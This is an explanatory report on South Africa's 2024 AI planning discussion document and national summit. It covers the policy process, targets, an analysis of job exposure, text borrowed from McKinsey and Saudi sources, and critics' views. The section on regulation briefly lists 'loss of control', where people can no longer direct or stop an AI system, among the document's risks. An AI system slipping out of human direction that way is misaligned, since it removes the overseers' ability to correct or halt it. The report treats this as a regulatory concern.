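# South Africa's 2024 AI planning discussion document and the National AI Government Summit

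## What were the discussion document and the summit, and why did they happen?

South Africa's National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Planning discussion document is a 53-page draft of a national plan for AI. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT), which leads on AI policy, presented it on 5 April 2024 at the National AI Government Summit, a one-day meeting in Auckland Park, Johannesburg. The document made non-binding proposals on skills, investment, ethics and regulation. The department wanted reactions from industry, universities and other interested groups before it took a plan to Cabinet.

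The DCDT then wrote a national AI policy framework, dated August 2024. It published a full draft policy in April 2026 and withdrew it sixteen days later.

### From discussion paper to policy

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) has a mandate to write and carry out policy on emerging technologies such as 5G networks, according to its *Annual Performance Plan* (2024). On AI, though, its role is mainly to coordinate. Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, the minister in 2020, described the department's work as pulling together the strategies that others in the sector put forward, according to SAnews' *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020). Much of the country's AI activity belongs to other ministries. Chiwewe and Marivate, in *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens*, credit the Department of Science and Innovation with the main research programmes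 and the Department of Higher Education and Training with skills forecasting. A national AI plan from the DCDT would therefore need the consent of other ministries, which run their own budgets.

They give that consent in Cabinet. Section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution gives the President and the other members of Cabinet, acting together, the power to develop and implement national policy, so a department can draft a policy but cannot adopt one alone. The Presidency's *National Policy Development Framework 2020* (2020) sets out a common procedure for departments and covers the policy-making cycle, standards and principles. Cabinet approved the framework on 2 December 2020.

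In outline, a department studies a problem and may issue a discussion paper to test ideas (the formal version is a Green Paper). It then writes a draft policy and takes it to Cabinet. If Cabinet agrees, the minister publishes the draft in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, and invites public comment. The department revises the text and Cabinet adopts a final version, often as a White Paper. Legislation normally follows only after that. The law firm Werksmans applied this sequence to AI in *The AI National Policy* (2024), writing that a national policy, once adopted as a White Paper, would inform any new law or regulatory instrument.

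The 2026 draft policy went through the middle stages of this process. The *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), gazetted by the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, records that Cabinet approved it on 25 March 2026, in combination with a special sitting on 1 April. The minister published the draft on 10 April and gave the public sixty days to respond.

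The 2024 discussion document came well before that point. AI Expo Africa's *National AI Summit to share the contents of draft National AI Plan* (2024), a notice from the organisers of a trade show, called the summit "a pre-policy process". The department would collect comments and work them into the draft before the plan entered the Cabinet system. "Pre-policy" is a fair description, since the document represented the thinking of one department and the formal round of public comment would come only after a Cabinet decision.

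### The commission and the institute

The official account of the summit's origins begins with the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (PC4IR). "Fourth industrial revolution", or 4IR, is a popular label in the South African government for economic change driven by AI, robotics and similar technologies. President Cyril Ramaphosa set up the commission in 2019 and chaired it. The deputy chair was Tshilidzi Marwala, who later, as a vice-chancellor, helped to launch the country's AI institute.

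The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) had to propose an overall national strategy for the 4IR and recommend which institutions should do what. Its gazetted *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) ties this work to poverty, unemployment and inequality, and reduces it to two concerns, the competitiveness of the economy and the wellbeing of the people. The commissioners also compared the 4IR strategies of other countries, including China, India, Kenya and Tunisia, and concluded from them that the state had to lead.

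Their report had eight priorities. When Ndabeni-Abrahams presented them in October 2020, she put investment in people first and an AI institute second. The others included a platform for advanced manufacturing, secure data that small businesses could use, incentives for new industries, and infrastructure. The argument for the institute was that South Africa needed its own AI capability, which other African states could then draw on.

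The extent of Cabinet's endorsement is less clear than later references to the report suggest. SAnews reported that Cabinet had approved the report in September 2020, but according to Mzekandaba (2020), in *SA's 4IR roadmap gets Cabinet nod*, Cabinet approved its publication in the Gazette. The notice of 23 October 2020 supports this account, since the minister published the report "for general information", which does not amount to adopting its recommendations as policy. Later ministers nonetheless treated the report as their mandate for work on AI.

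The first large result was the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa (AIISA), which opened on 30 November 2022 at the Johannesburg Business School. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) founded it with the University of Johannesburg and the Tshwane University of Technology (TUT) in Pretoria. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, by then the minister, had promised the institute in her budget speech that year. The DCDT's *Minister Khumbudzo Ntshavheni launches Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa* (2022) presented the launch as fulfilling one of the commission's recommendations.

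AIISA works through university hubs, each with its own field. At the launch, Marwala said the commission had wanted a common base for applying AI to health, agriculture, finance, mining, manufacturing and government, alongside work on regulation (University of Johannesburg, *UJ, TUT and Department of Communications and Digital Technologies launch AI Institute*, 2022). Cabinet also expected the institute to stimulate growth, address unemployment and expand the teaching of robotics and coding in public schools, according to SAnews' *Cabinet welcomes launch of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Institute of SA* (2022).

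In its invitation, the DCDT had announced that both hubs would open on the same November afternoon, but the TUT hub launched later, on 24 March 2023, according to the University of Johannesburg's *UJ and TUT collaborate to launch TUT Hub of the AI Institute* (2023).

### Pressure from outside

In a short notice on the day of the summit, *Mondli Gungubele addresses National Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), TimesLIVE traced the event directly to the commission's report, which had stressed the need for a comprehensive approach to adopting AI. This explains why the DCDT thought the job was its own, but it doesn't explain the timing well, because the summit took place almost three and a half years after the report was gazetted.

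In between, generative AI, which produces text and images on request, had brought the subject to general notice after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and South Africa had begun to look late compared with other African countries. Nathan-Ross Adams, a lawyer at the firm Michalsons, told Mzekandaba (2024), in *South Africa's draft AI strategy needs more work, say pundits*, that Kenya, Morocco, Egypt and Madagascar had all released national AI strategies, and that South Africa, as one of the continent's economic hubs, would soon have looked uninterested had it stayed silent. Anish Kurien, acting director of the TUT hub, told the same reporter that some African countries were quite far ahead with published policies, and that the summit was South Africa's way of formalising its own effort.

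Neither man spoke for the department, and the list of front-runners depends on what one counts. DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) names Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia as examples of African states with national AI policies. Only Egypt is also on Adams's list. Competition with Nigeria, which commentators in 2024 often presented as South Africa's rival, is a weak explanation for the document, because the South African draft already existed when Nigeria's government brought together 120 researchers and practitioners to write a strategy in April 2024.

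Mzekandaba cited a 2022 index of governments' readiness for AI, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, which ranked South Africa 68th of 181 countries even though it had no published AI strategy. The index report also suggested that a South African strategy could become a model for states with less capacity to write their own.

South Africa also lacked a comprehensive national AI strategy, which Chiwewe and Marivate, both South African AI specialists, described as the overriding challenge for AI in the country. They also mention that the National Advisory Council on Innovation had separately started work on recommendations for such a strategy, with the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body, in the lead. This separate effort may help explain why the DCDT's minister said the plan aimed to "encompass all" of the country's scattered AI initiatives.

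### The summit of 5 April 2024

The summit took place on a Friday at AIISA's hub at the University of Johannesburg. Mondli Gungubele, the third communications minister since the commission reported, convened it and gave the keynote address. The invitation went to "key stakeholders and the ICT industry", and the day included speeches, panel discussions and an exhibition. Nick Bradshaw, who chaired a panel, had founded the South African Artificial Intelligence Association, a new industry body whose members attended and exhibited. He wanted the national strategy to prioritise growth, trade and investment, along with equality and inclusion.

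Khumalo (2024), in *Gungubele*, quoted Gungubele's two reasons for holding the summit. He said every nation had a duty to use AI to get the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals back on track by 2030, and he warned that South Africa and the continent might fall behind as generative AI took off. He told the audience that government and the sector were there "to initiate a policy regulatory framework" that would turn advances in AI to human good.

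Mining Weekly's *DCDT to establish artificial intelligence advisory panel*, published later that month, shares passages with the speech and gives more of his argument. He argued that South Africa had to be among the first to produce and adopt digital technology if it was to remain a relevant trading partner, so government was setting priorities and deadlines. He also said that international bodies differ in their approach to AI. Some start from the good it can do or from human rights, and others from the ethical challenge it poses. South Africa followed the PC4IR report, which treats AI as a tool for social and economic prosperity.

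He spoke about regulation only in general terms, saying that policy and governance frameworks had to adapt "to protect globally agreed human rights". *Towards a Regulatory Framework for Ethical Artificial Intelligence in South Africa* (Fokane, 2024) also quotes this line from the launch. In the reported passages, he did not choose between a single AI law and rules for each sector. Werksmans' lawyers inferred from the speech and the document that the department intended to regulate AI in some form, but added that the document did not settle how.

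The economic case rested on a study by the consultancy Access Partnership, cited by Gungubele, which estimated that AI could bring South Africa, Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya combined benefits worth about $136 billion. Chiwewe and Marivate cite Access Partnership's figure for South Africa alone, which is up to $52.2 billion by 2030, or a little under two-fifths of the total. That figure is a consultancy's upper estimate of the potential benefit.

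He was most concrete about AIISA. The institute had begun with the sectors that mattered most to the economy, he explained, and he went through the hubs in turn:

| Hub | Field | Position at the time of the summit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Johannesburg | Manufacturing, close to 14% of GDP | Open |
| Tshwane University of Technology | Automotive industry | Open |
| Central University of Technology, Free State | Agriculture and farming | Launch under way |
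| Military Academy, Saldanha | Defence | Launch planned before the end of May |

The defence hub seems to have kept to its timetable. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Minister Mondli Gungubele launches fourth hub of Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2024) invited journalists to Saldanha on 3 May. Mining Weekly also reported that Gungubele wanted at least eleven hubs, in fields such as health, the built environment, media and languages, and the just energy transition, as South Africans call the move away from coal. Only two were open after sixteen months.

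### The date and standing of the document

The discussion document's cover is dated October 2023, but the text cites figures dated 4 December 2023, so someone was still working on it in December or later.

Sources also differ on when the department published the document. The Mail & Guardian's *A strong South Africa AI plan could protect economy* (2024) gives late March 2024, while BusinessTech's *South Africa's proposed AI plan needs a rework* (2024) and the US International Trade Administration's *South Africa Information Technology Country launches draft National AI Strategy* (2024) give 5 April. The department may have sent copies to invited guests or put the file online in the week or so before the event, which would reconcile the two dates, but this is a guess. 5 April is the safer date for the public launch.

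The document's disclaimer states that it is for discussion only, but reports from the same few weeks refer to it as a draft plan, a draft strategy and a discussion document, sometimes within one article. The International Trade Administration told American exporters that South Africa had "released the National AI Plan", though it added that the plan was still under consideration. The department was partly responsible for the confusion, because it had presented a "draft National AI Plan" to the summit while promising a "draft National AI Policy" at the end of the process. A policy sets the government's position and prepares for legislation, while a plan assigns tasks and dates.

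The order of the next steps was not entirely clear. Fin24's *It should be completely reworked* (2024) reported that key stakeholders would receive the provisions for feedback before Cabinet saw them. An AI Expert Advisory Council, whose members the minister had yet to appoint, would help to shape the strategy. Formal public comment would follow Cabinet's review. The DCDT also promised seminars in the provinces. Mining Weekly placed these within the public comment period, while Fokane wrote only that they would precede the final plan. The difference matters to anyone outside Johannesburg who hoped to be heard, because seminars during the comment period would have come after Cabinet had approved a text. The schedule was also tight, with a national election due on 29 May, less than eight weeks after the summit.

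## What did the discussion document propose?

The discussion document covers AI in the rest of the world, then South Africa's position, and then the plan. The International Trade Administration described the plan as an attempt at a step-by-step roadmap for developing and using AI, in line with the National Development Plan, the government's long-term programme to 2030.

### Four priorities

The department gave the plan four core priorities:

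- a national AI agenda that favours industries in which South Africa can compete
- AI skills
- softening the effect of AI on existing jobs
- creating extra jobs

Two of the four are about employment, which is unsurprising given South Africa's high unemployment. The official rate was 32.6% in the second quarter of 2023, according to *Labour update*, an Investec Bank note (Hodes, 2023). The expanded rate, which also counts people who want work but have stopped looking for it, was 42.1%.

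The priorities can conflict. A car plant that adopts AI to compete with foreign plants may need fewer people for each vehicle it builds, but it may also win more orders and hire more workers. The balance between these effects will differ between industries, so the choice of industries affects both the employment and growth goals. The department narrowed its agenda to five priority sectors, much as AIISA had given each hub its own field.

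### The targets

The department's most ambitious target was for 30% of the workforce to have basic skills in AI and data. That is about 7.3 million people if "workforce" means everyone in the labour force, or about 4.9 million if it means only people with jobs. Even the smaller number would require more than 800,000 people to complete training every year from 2024 to 2030. Whether that is feasible depends on what counts as basic skills, since a short online course costs far less than a term at a college.

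The plan also calls for 20,000 specialists and 5,000 experts. These targets are much smaller, with one specialist for every 245 to 365 people with basic training, but they may be harder to reach because specialists take years to train and can emigrate or work remotely for foreign companies.

The department also wanted 100 to 300 AI startups, but a count of startups doesn't measure how many people they employ or how long they last. It set goals for South Africa's place in international rankings, which depend partly on what other countries do.

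The investment target is "70 Bn", with no currency given. The International Trade Administration read this as 70 billion rand, or about $3.7 billion, by 2030, from government, local investors and foreign direct investment combined. That is almost certainly right, because 70 billion dollars would be about 1.3 trillion rand, more than even Access Partnership's upper estimate of AI's benefits to South Africa. Still, the document should have stated the currency, since the two readings differ by a factor of nearly nineteen. In either currency, the figure is a hoped-for total of government and private spending, not a budget.

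### How many jobs are exposed to AI?

The department also estimated how many jobs AI could affect. It took 40% of a labour force of 24,267,566 people, which gives about 9.7 million jobs "exposed" to AI. The research behind the percentage does not support treating this total as a forecast of job losses, and the total is also too high.

The percentage matches a result that Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues reported in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (2023), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They studied workers in six countries, including South Africa, for which they used a 2019 labour survey. They started with an existing index of how far AI overlaps with each occupation, which links ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities. Understanding speech, for example, scores 0.89 for its relation to translation and 0.37 for image recognition.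 An occupation's exposure is an average of such scores, weighted by how common and how important each ability is in the job.

High exposure means that AI can do tasks the job requires. An employer might respond by cutting staff or by giving the same staff better tools, and the index does not predict which.

To separate these cases, Pizzinelli and colleagues added a measure of complementarity, meaning the potential for AI to support a worker instead of replacing one. They chose eleven features of working conditions, including the consequences of errors, responsibility for other people's health and the amount of face-to-face contact, and added the level of training the job requires. They grouped these into six components and averaged them into a score, θ, between 0 and 1. The lowest score, 0.31, belongs to people who cut and trim materials by hand, and the highest, 0.78, to oral surgeons. Then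 they reduced each occupation's exposure accordingly:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

Hand cutters keep their full exposure score because the bracket equals 1. An occupation with the median θ of 0.58 keeps 73% of its score, and an oral surgeon keeps 53%. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure before the adjustment, but telemarketers have very little complementarity because software can take over much of their work, such as describing products and recording customers' details. Lawyers are more likely to use AI as a tool.

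For the country comparison, the researchers split occupations at the median of both exposure and complementarity. Nearly 40% of South African workers were in high-exposure occupations. About half of these, or 20% of all workers, were in occupations with high complementarity, where AI is more likely to raise productivity. The other 20% were at greatest risk of replacement. Even on the department's own base of 24.3 million, the riskier group would number about 4.9 million people.

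That base is wrong because the IMF study covered only people with jobs, including informal and self-employed workers. The department's total matches the official labour force for the second quarter of 2023, which Hodes breaks down into 16.3 million employed and 7.9 million unemployed people, who have no current occupation for AI to affect. The 9.7 million exposed jobs would be 59% of the 16.3 million jobs. IMF researchers (2024) later reported roughly the same share, 60%, for advanced economies, where far more people work as managers and professionals.

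The result changes a good deal with the base and the threshold:

| Calculation | People |
| --- | --- |
| 40% of the labour force, as in the discussion document | 9.7 million |
| 40% of people with jobs | 6.5 million |
| 20% of people with jobs (high exposure, low complementarity) | 3.3 million |
| Under 15% of people with jobs (the most exposed fifth of occupations) | Under 2.5 million |

None of these is a good estimate of future job losses. "High exposure" here means only that an occupation ranks above the median. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that the underlying index ranks occupations against one another and is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the number of exposed workers. The scores also come from American descriptions of each occupation, so the method assumes that a clerk in South Africa does much the same work as one in the United States. The study leaves out differences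 between countries in the infrastructure AI needs.

High complementarity does not protect workers who lack the skills to use AI, and the researchers expected the distinction to weaken as AI became more accurate and people trusted it with more responsibility. The later IMF figures for emerging markets as a group are also less favourable. They put 16% of jobs in the high-exposure group that AI is likely to help and 24% in the group it is more likely to replace. *Disruption without Dividend* (2026), an International Labour Organization working paper, is closer to the original result on potential benefits. It found that developing economies are less exposed to automation than advanced ones, with comparable potential for generative AI to assist workers.

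For the plan's third priority, knowing who is exposed is more useful than knowing how many are. In South Africa, women are more exposed than men, and more of them are at risk of replacement because they hold a larger share of clerical jobs. Across all six countries, Pizzinelli and colleagues found that jobs with high exposure and low complementarity are spread fairly evenly over the earnings scale, while the jobs that AI is likely to help are mostly at the top, especially in emerging markets. A department that wanted to soften the effect on jobs would therefore have good reason to start with clerical workers and to avoid training mainly graduates who were already likely to gain.

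### Who would run the plan

The proposed structure has Cabinet at the top, followed by the communications minister, with an AI Expert Advisory Council to advise. AIISA comes below them, with its hubs and three offices.

Cabinet would adopt the policy, and the minister would remain responsible for it, lead the work and appoint the council. According to Mining Weekly, Gungubele described the council as a group of eminent persons who would guide the country in developing and implementing AI policy and regulation. AIISA would do the practical work through its hubs.

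This gives the DCDT a clear chain of authority from the minister to the laboratories, but only within one department. If another ministry declined to pay for its part of the plan, the dispute would have to go to Cabinet.

### The approach to regulation

The document lists risks from AI and factors to guide the government in regulating it. One risk is loss of control, meaning that people might no longer be able to direct or stop an AI system. Addressing this risk would call for tests before a system goes into use, and for technical staff able to judge the results. By contrast, a regulator can often deal with a biased hiring tool or a leak of personal data after a complaint, by ordering the company to change its product or pay compensation.

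The department used the European Union's AI Act as its main reference point. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, places heavy duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, requires disclosure for some others, and leaves most alone. EU institutions were still negotiating the text in October 2023, the date on the discussion document's cover, and the European Parliament passed it only in March 2024, about three weeks before the summit.

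The department also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed for a limited time. This is compatible with the EU Act, which also provides for sandboxes. A sandbox would let South African officials learn how AI products behave before writing permanent rules. But supervision takes staff time, so a regulator with few specialists could supervise only a handful of companies at once.

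The document suggests separate AI legislation, but its wording is tentative enough that Bhagattjee and Stephens (2024), in *An initial step to establish an AI policy and regulatory framework*, wrote only that it "seems to propose" a new law. The alternative would be to adapt existing laws and leave banks, hospitals and employers to their current regulators. A single Act would give everyone the same definitions and cover uses that fall between regulators. However, it would take longer to pass, and would need either a new regulator or an existing one to take on the work.

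### The timetable

The main dates run from 2024 to 2028:

| Year | Planned step |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | AI Expert Advisory Council |
| 2025 | 11 AIISA hubs |
| 2026 | AI regulation |
| 2027 | Central computing power |
| 2028 | Centre for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT |

The proposed order is mostly sensible. The council would be in place in time to advise on regulation, and the language model centre would open after the computers it needs were available. But all eleven hubs would open before the shared computing power arrived, so until 2027 they would presumably have to use their universities' machines or rent capacity from commercial providers.

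The pace is harder to defend. With two hubs open at the time of the summit, the department needed nine more by the end of 2025, or one about every ten weeks. The date for regulation was also very early, if regulation meant an Act of Parliament. The EU's AI Act took almost three years to go from the European Commission's proposal to the European Parliament's vote. South Africa would have had slightly less time than that to finish a national policy and then pass a law based on it.

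The plan does not give each action a budget or a responsible body, a gap that experts soon raised with Fin24. The target of teaching basic AI skills to several million people could fall to the higher education department, employers or AIISA, and each would need a different source of money. Without a named body, no official has to request the funds or explain a missed deadline. The problem is more serious for the central computing power planned for 2027, because someone would have to order the equipment, find a site with reliable electricity and pay the running costs every year.

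## Whose expertise and whose text lay behind the document?

The DCDT could draw on advice from the PC4IR. It also wanted a council of outside experts, but had not yet appointed one when it presented the plan. Much of the plan's wording had already appeared elsewhere. Its priorities closely match those in a 2019 report by the consultancy McKinsey, and its targets resemble those in Saudi Arabia's 2020 AI strategy.

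### The commission's advice

The PC4IR drew its members from universities, business and civil society. As Chiwewe and Marivate recount, it recommended that the state have its own capacity to research and implement AI. It also noted a shortage of people with AI skills, the need for data centres and broadband, and the importance of privacy and transparency for public trust. Its clearest influence on the plan is the central role of AIISA.

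The minister was still citing the commission while his department worked on the plan. In a November 2023 speech to the AI Expo Africa trade show (Gungubele, 2023, *Minister Mondli Gungubele*), he quoted the commission's advice to use AI to save energy in homes, municipalities and the country as a whole. He also said the department was "currently developing an AI National Plan" for both generative and applied AI.

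Advice like this could justify having a plan and an institute, but the drafters couldn't use it to work out how many AI specialists the country needed. The Saudi material is also unlikely to have come from the commission's research on other countries, which covered 13 national strategies but not Saudi Arabia's. The Saudi government published its AI strategy in October 2020, the same month the South African minister gazetted the commission's finished report.

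### The council

The DCDT acknowledged in the discussion document that internal constraints had hindered the creation of the AI Expert Advisory Council. The form of the body was also undecided, as the document mentioned either a ministerial advisory council or a panel of experts, according to Engineering News. At the time of the summit, Gungubele still intended to appoint the members "in due course".

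Accounts of the council's job differ too. Gungubele had spoken of guidance on policy and regulation, but Fokane wrote that it would help develop a national AI strategy, which would then inform the final plan. If Fokane is right, any delay in appointing the council would either hold up the plan or leave it without the council's advice.

In the meantime, Gungubele put Vukosi Marivate in charge of the search for members. Marivate is a professor of computer science at the University of Pretoria who works on language processing and co-founded the company Lelapa AI. He would head a task force that, together with the department, would recommend experts for the council. Digital Watch's *South Africa to establish AI expert advisory council to shape future regulations* described him as leading the council itself. Engineering News is probably more accurate here, since it distinguishes the temporary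 task force from the council.

In November 2024 Creamer Media, which publishes Engineering News, reported that the DCDT had established the council in April. In April, however, it had reported only that the department was "preparing to establish" a council, and the November article names no members and describes no meeting. Most likely, a reporter summarised the earlier story and mistakenly described the planned council as already established.

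The department does not appear to have announced any members. Chiwewe and Marivate's chapter on South Africa, published in February 2025, lists the bodies that oversee AI and related technologies but not the council, although one of the two had been in charge of finding its members. The omission suggests that the council never started work, but this is weak evidence because the chapter is mainly about science policy and they may have written it months before it was published.

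Politics may have played a part. After the May 2024 election, Gungubele became deputy minister under Solly Malatsi and could no longer appoint the council he had promised. That doesn't explain why Malatsi did not appoint one himself.

### The network of 2025

Gungubele returned to the idea of outside experts on 7 August 2025, when he convened a meeting in Pretoria about a National AI Network of Experts. Mkize (2025), writing for the Tshwane University of Technology, reported that the network would prepare implementation plans for individual sectors, to be ready when Cabinet approved an AI policy. The participants included Microsoft, Meta, two state research councils, two universities and the local government association.

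The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies seems to have used another name for the same event. Its *Communications and Digital Technologies on launch of national AI stakeholder forum* describes the launch of a forum in Pretoria and includes a sentence from Gungubele's speech that Mkize also quotes. It describes the gathering as a platform for continuing collaboration between government, universities, companies and civil society, and does not mention sector plans. The network may have been one product of a broader forum, or the organisers may not have settled on a name.

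Neither account mentions the 2024 council, and the network looks like a poor replacement for it. The council would have been made up of individuals advising the minister while the department was still writing the policy, whereas the network was to help carry out a policy that the DCDT was already preparing for Cabinet. Organisations could also join the network. Research ICT Africa's *RIA joins National AI Network of Experts* (2025) announced in September that the research institute had become a member, after working with the department during South Africa's G20 presidency. Companies such as Microsoft and Meta know a great deal about AI, but they would also have to comply with whatever rules the policy led to, so a minister who wants independent advice on those rules has reason to look elsewhere.

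Marivate later joined an official panel with a published list of members, alongside Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, Malatsi appointed the panel in 2026, two years after the discussion document, to review the withdrawn draft policy.

### The McKinsey passages

The discussion document's four core priorities follow, almost word for word, McKinsey's September 2019 report on the future of work in South Africa. In one passage, the drafters replaced McKinsey's "digital" with "AI".

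The substitution matters because not all digital technology is AI. A shop can take orders online without using any AI, so evidence that digital technology creates jobs doesn't necessarily show that AI will. McKinsey was also writing three years before ChatGPT's release, when few people expected software to draft letters and reports for office workers.

Still, the borrowing probably did little harm. McKinsey's analysis was at least about South Africa, and its priorities are broad enough to suit most new technologies. A government worried about unemployment would want to train people and protect jobs whether the change came from AI or online shopping. The four priorities show little of what the DCDT thought was different about AI.

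### The Saudi passages

The second source is a strategy from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government body that runs the kingdom's AI programme. SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) sets targets for 2030, and most of the discussion document's headline targets have a close counterpart there:

| Target | Discussion document | Saudi strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workforce with basic skills | 30% | About 40% |
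| Specialists | 20,000 | About 15,000 |
| Experts | 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| Startups | 100 to 300 | About 300 |
| Investment | "70 Bn", no currency | About 75 billion riyals |

Both governments also set goals for their place in international rankings. Both texts divide the people they want to train into a general workforce with basic skills, a smaller group of specialists and an even smaller group of experts. SDAIA defines specialists as graduates in the field and experts as specialists who work on innovation. These shared categories are stronger evidence than the numbers, since officials everywhere like round figures and any AI plan might count startups.

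The resemblance extends to the aspirations, the table of activities and the five priority sectors. SDAIA organised its strategy into 15 streams of work under six dimensions: ambition, skills, policies and regulations, investment, research and innovation, and ecosystem. The discussion document also refers to six dimensions but lists only five. The simplest explanation is that someone left one out and forgot to change the number.

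Another trace is the phrase "giga projects". This is the Saudi government's name for its largest construction schemes, such as the new city of NEOM, and SDAIA wanted to test AI in them. South Africa has no government programme of that name. Both texts also misspell the name of John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as "John McCarty".

The South African plan and the Saudi strategy also share a passage about data as "the new oil". That phrase is weak evidence on its own because it is a cliché; Gungubele used it in his November 2023 speech and credited it to Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. The misspelled name and the giga projects are much harder to explain as coincidence. Together with the matching structure, they make it very likely that the South African plan contains text from the Saudi strategy or from something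 closely related to it.

It is unknown how the shared wording got into the discussion document. A drafter may have copied it from the published strategy, a consultant may have supplied both governments with similar material, or the Saudis may have offered their own text. The last is plausible because the discussion document lists SDAIA among the bodies that had approached the DCDT. That approach could have been anything from a courtesy call to a proposal to work together, and the shared wording doesn't show which.

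### Was the borrowing a problem?

Governments often adapt one another's plans. SDAIA estimated in 2020 that about 50 governments had written or were writing an AI strategy, so a department starting later could learn from a good deal of earlier work. Johan Steyn, who runs a business education site on AI, told Mzekandaba that South Africa should look at what others had already done. In 2026 the department's director-general told Parliament that officials had also used a translated document from Chile as background for the draft policy that followed the discussion document, Moonstone reported.

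The DCDT also protected itself somewhat with a disclaimer in the discussion document, promising that a final version would give proper sources for borrowed quotations. That is reasonable in an early draft, but a target or a table of activities is not a quotation in the usual sense, so a careful editor could have kept the promise and still left the origin of the numbers unclear.

This matters most for a consultation paper. People asked to comment on a 30% target would probably assume that officials had based it on a study of the South African workforce. If the department had presented it as the Saudi target minus ten percentage points, they would naturally have asked why it subtracted ten.

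Nathan-Ross Adams, the lawyer at Michalsons, told Mzekandaba that the document contained a lot of academic insight and material from global consulting firms, which did not fit "SA's reality". Steyn also found it academic in places and said this was because it had been "written by academics", though he named none. Adams's complaint applies more to the Saudi passages than to the McKinsey ones, since McKinsey had at least studied the South African labour market.

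### Targets without a South African calculation

Someone changed the Saudi numbers, lowering the share of the workforce with basic skills, raising the number of specialists and turning the startup target into a range. These changes suggest some thought about local conditions, but the document doesn't show how the new figures were calculated. The published Saudi strategy doesn't show how the original figures were calculated either.

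The changes also required South Africa to train people faster than Saudi Arabia, which the drafters may not have intended. Saudi Arabia gave itself about ten years to train 40% of its workforce, or roughly four percentage points a year if it started from zero. South Africa would have had less than seven years, from the summit to the end of 2030, to train 30%, or about four and a half points a year. The difference is larger for specialists, at about 3,000 a year in South Africa compared with 1,500 in Saudi Arabia.

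The investment target, by contrast, fell in value by more than four-fifths, although the number barely changed. SDAIA's target was 75 billion riyals (about $20 billion), with 30 billion from abroad and 45 billion from local investors, against 70 billion rand ($3.7 billion). A drafter who deleted the Saudi currency and forgot to add another would have produced this gap, although this is a guess.

Saudi Arabia also had resources that the DCDT lacked. The crown prince chairs SDAIA, which reports directly to the country's top leadership, and the strategy included a fund to attract private investors by reducing their risk. Even if the two countries had been otherwise alike, a target that was ambitious for SDAIA would be harder for a department that depended on other ministries' budgets.

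South African figures were available. Chiwewe and Marivate mention a DCDT programme that aims to train 500,000 people in digital and future skills. The 30% target covers at least 4.9 million people, almost ten times as many. The department could have used what that programme cost per person and how many people finished it to estimate what a larger one would need. For specialists, it could have started with the number of university AI courses, which rose from two in 2017 to 54 in 2023, and estimated how many graduates they produced and how many of those left the country.

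The same exercise makes the investment target look more reasonable. Chiwewe and Marivate put venture capital investment in South African AI at $213 million in 2021. Spread evenly over the years to 2030, the target of 70 billion rand comes to about $550 million a year, roughly two and a half times as much. Since the target also includes government spending and other kinds of private investment, it is plausible, though the department did not justify it.

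The priority sectors are harder to defend. SDAIA chose education, government, healthcare, energy and mobility after looking at Saudi Arabia's development programme, GDP and budget, and the South African list is similar. Health and government had some local basis, since Marwala had named both at AIISA's launch. But the Saudi list omits manufacturing, agriculture and mining, which Chiwewe and Marivate put first among South Africa's priorities for AI. If the DCDT had allocated funding by the plan's five sectors, it might have had to exclude AIISA's new hubs for manufacturing and agriculture.

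## What did critics say, and what did the August 2024 framework keep?

The experts who commented on the discussion document in April 2024 disagreed about whether the DCDT should have published it, and few defended its details. The 2024 framework kept the document's ethical principles but dropped its targets, dates and institutions.

### Critics and supporters

The harshest critic was Lucien Pierce, a partner at the law firm Phukubje Pierce Masithela. He wrote on LinkedIn that the document was long, full of jargon and errors, and unfinished in places, Mzekandaba reported. His main objection was that nobody could tell who had to deliver what. He also found the concept of "Centralised Computing Power" unclear and the dates for regulation and infrastructure unrealistic, according to BusinessTech. He wanted the department to rework the whole text before anyone commented on it.

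Bhagattjee and Stephens, lawyers at Werksmans, found the document repetitive and contradictory, and largely a list of options and material from elsewhere. They still saw it as progress and expected a better version to follow.

Pierce's proposal had a drawback, because outsiders usually have less influence over a text that officials have already refined. But people also need something definite to respond to. A bank, for example, can comment much more usefully on a proposed rule for credit scoring than on a list of ways to regulate AI.

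Nathan-Ross Adams of Michalsons called the document "okay as a start". He thought the commercial parts were strong, but he found too little about ordinary South Africans and small businesses, and no link to the draft National Data and Cloud Policy. He also said that governments internationally usually write a strategy, then a policy and then regulation. The DCDT went from a draft plan to a policy framework in four months without finalising the plan.

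Johan Steyn was kinder about the text, which he found comprehensive and well thought through. But he worried that schools did not produce enough learners ready for work or further study, and he wanted the education minister, teachers and community leaders involved. This is a more serious problem than jargon, which an editor can fix, because the DCDT's training targets depended on schools it does not run.

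Anish Kurien, acting director of an AIISA hub, saw the summit as formalising South Africa's work on AI and expected parts of the document to end up in regulation. He told Mzekandaba that the country was behind on AI policy but ahead in other areas. His position gave him a stake in the plan, which put the institute at its centre.

Fokane, writing for the digital rights organisation CIPESA, paid more attention to rights. She listed the document's six ethical principles: accountability, inclusivity, safety and reliability, fairness, transparency, and privacy and security. She found its treatment of disinformation, bias, copyright and privacy too thin, and pointed out that it would allow "even some degree of self-regulation". She also noted its proposal for a social support fund for workers affected by AI, which few other commentators mentioned.

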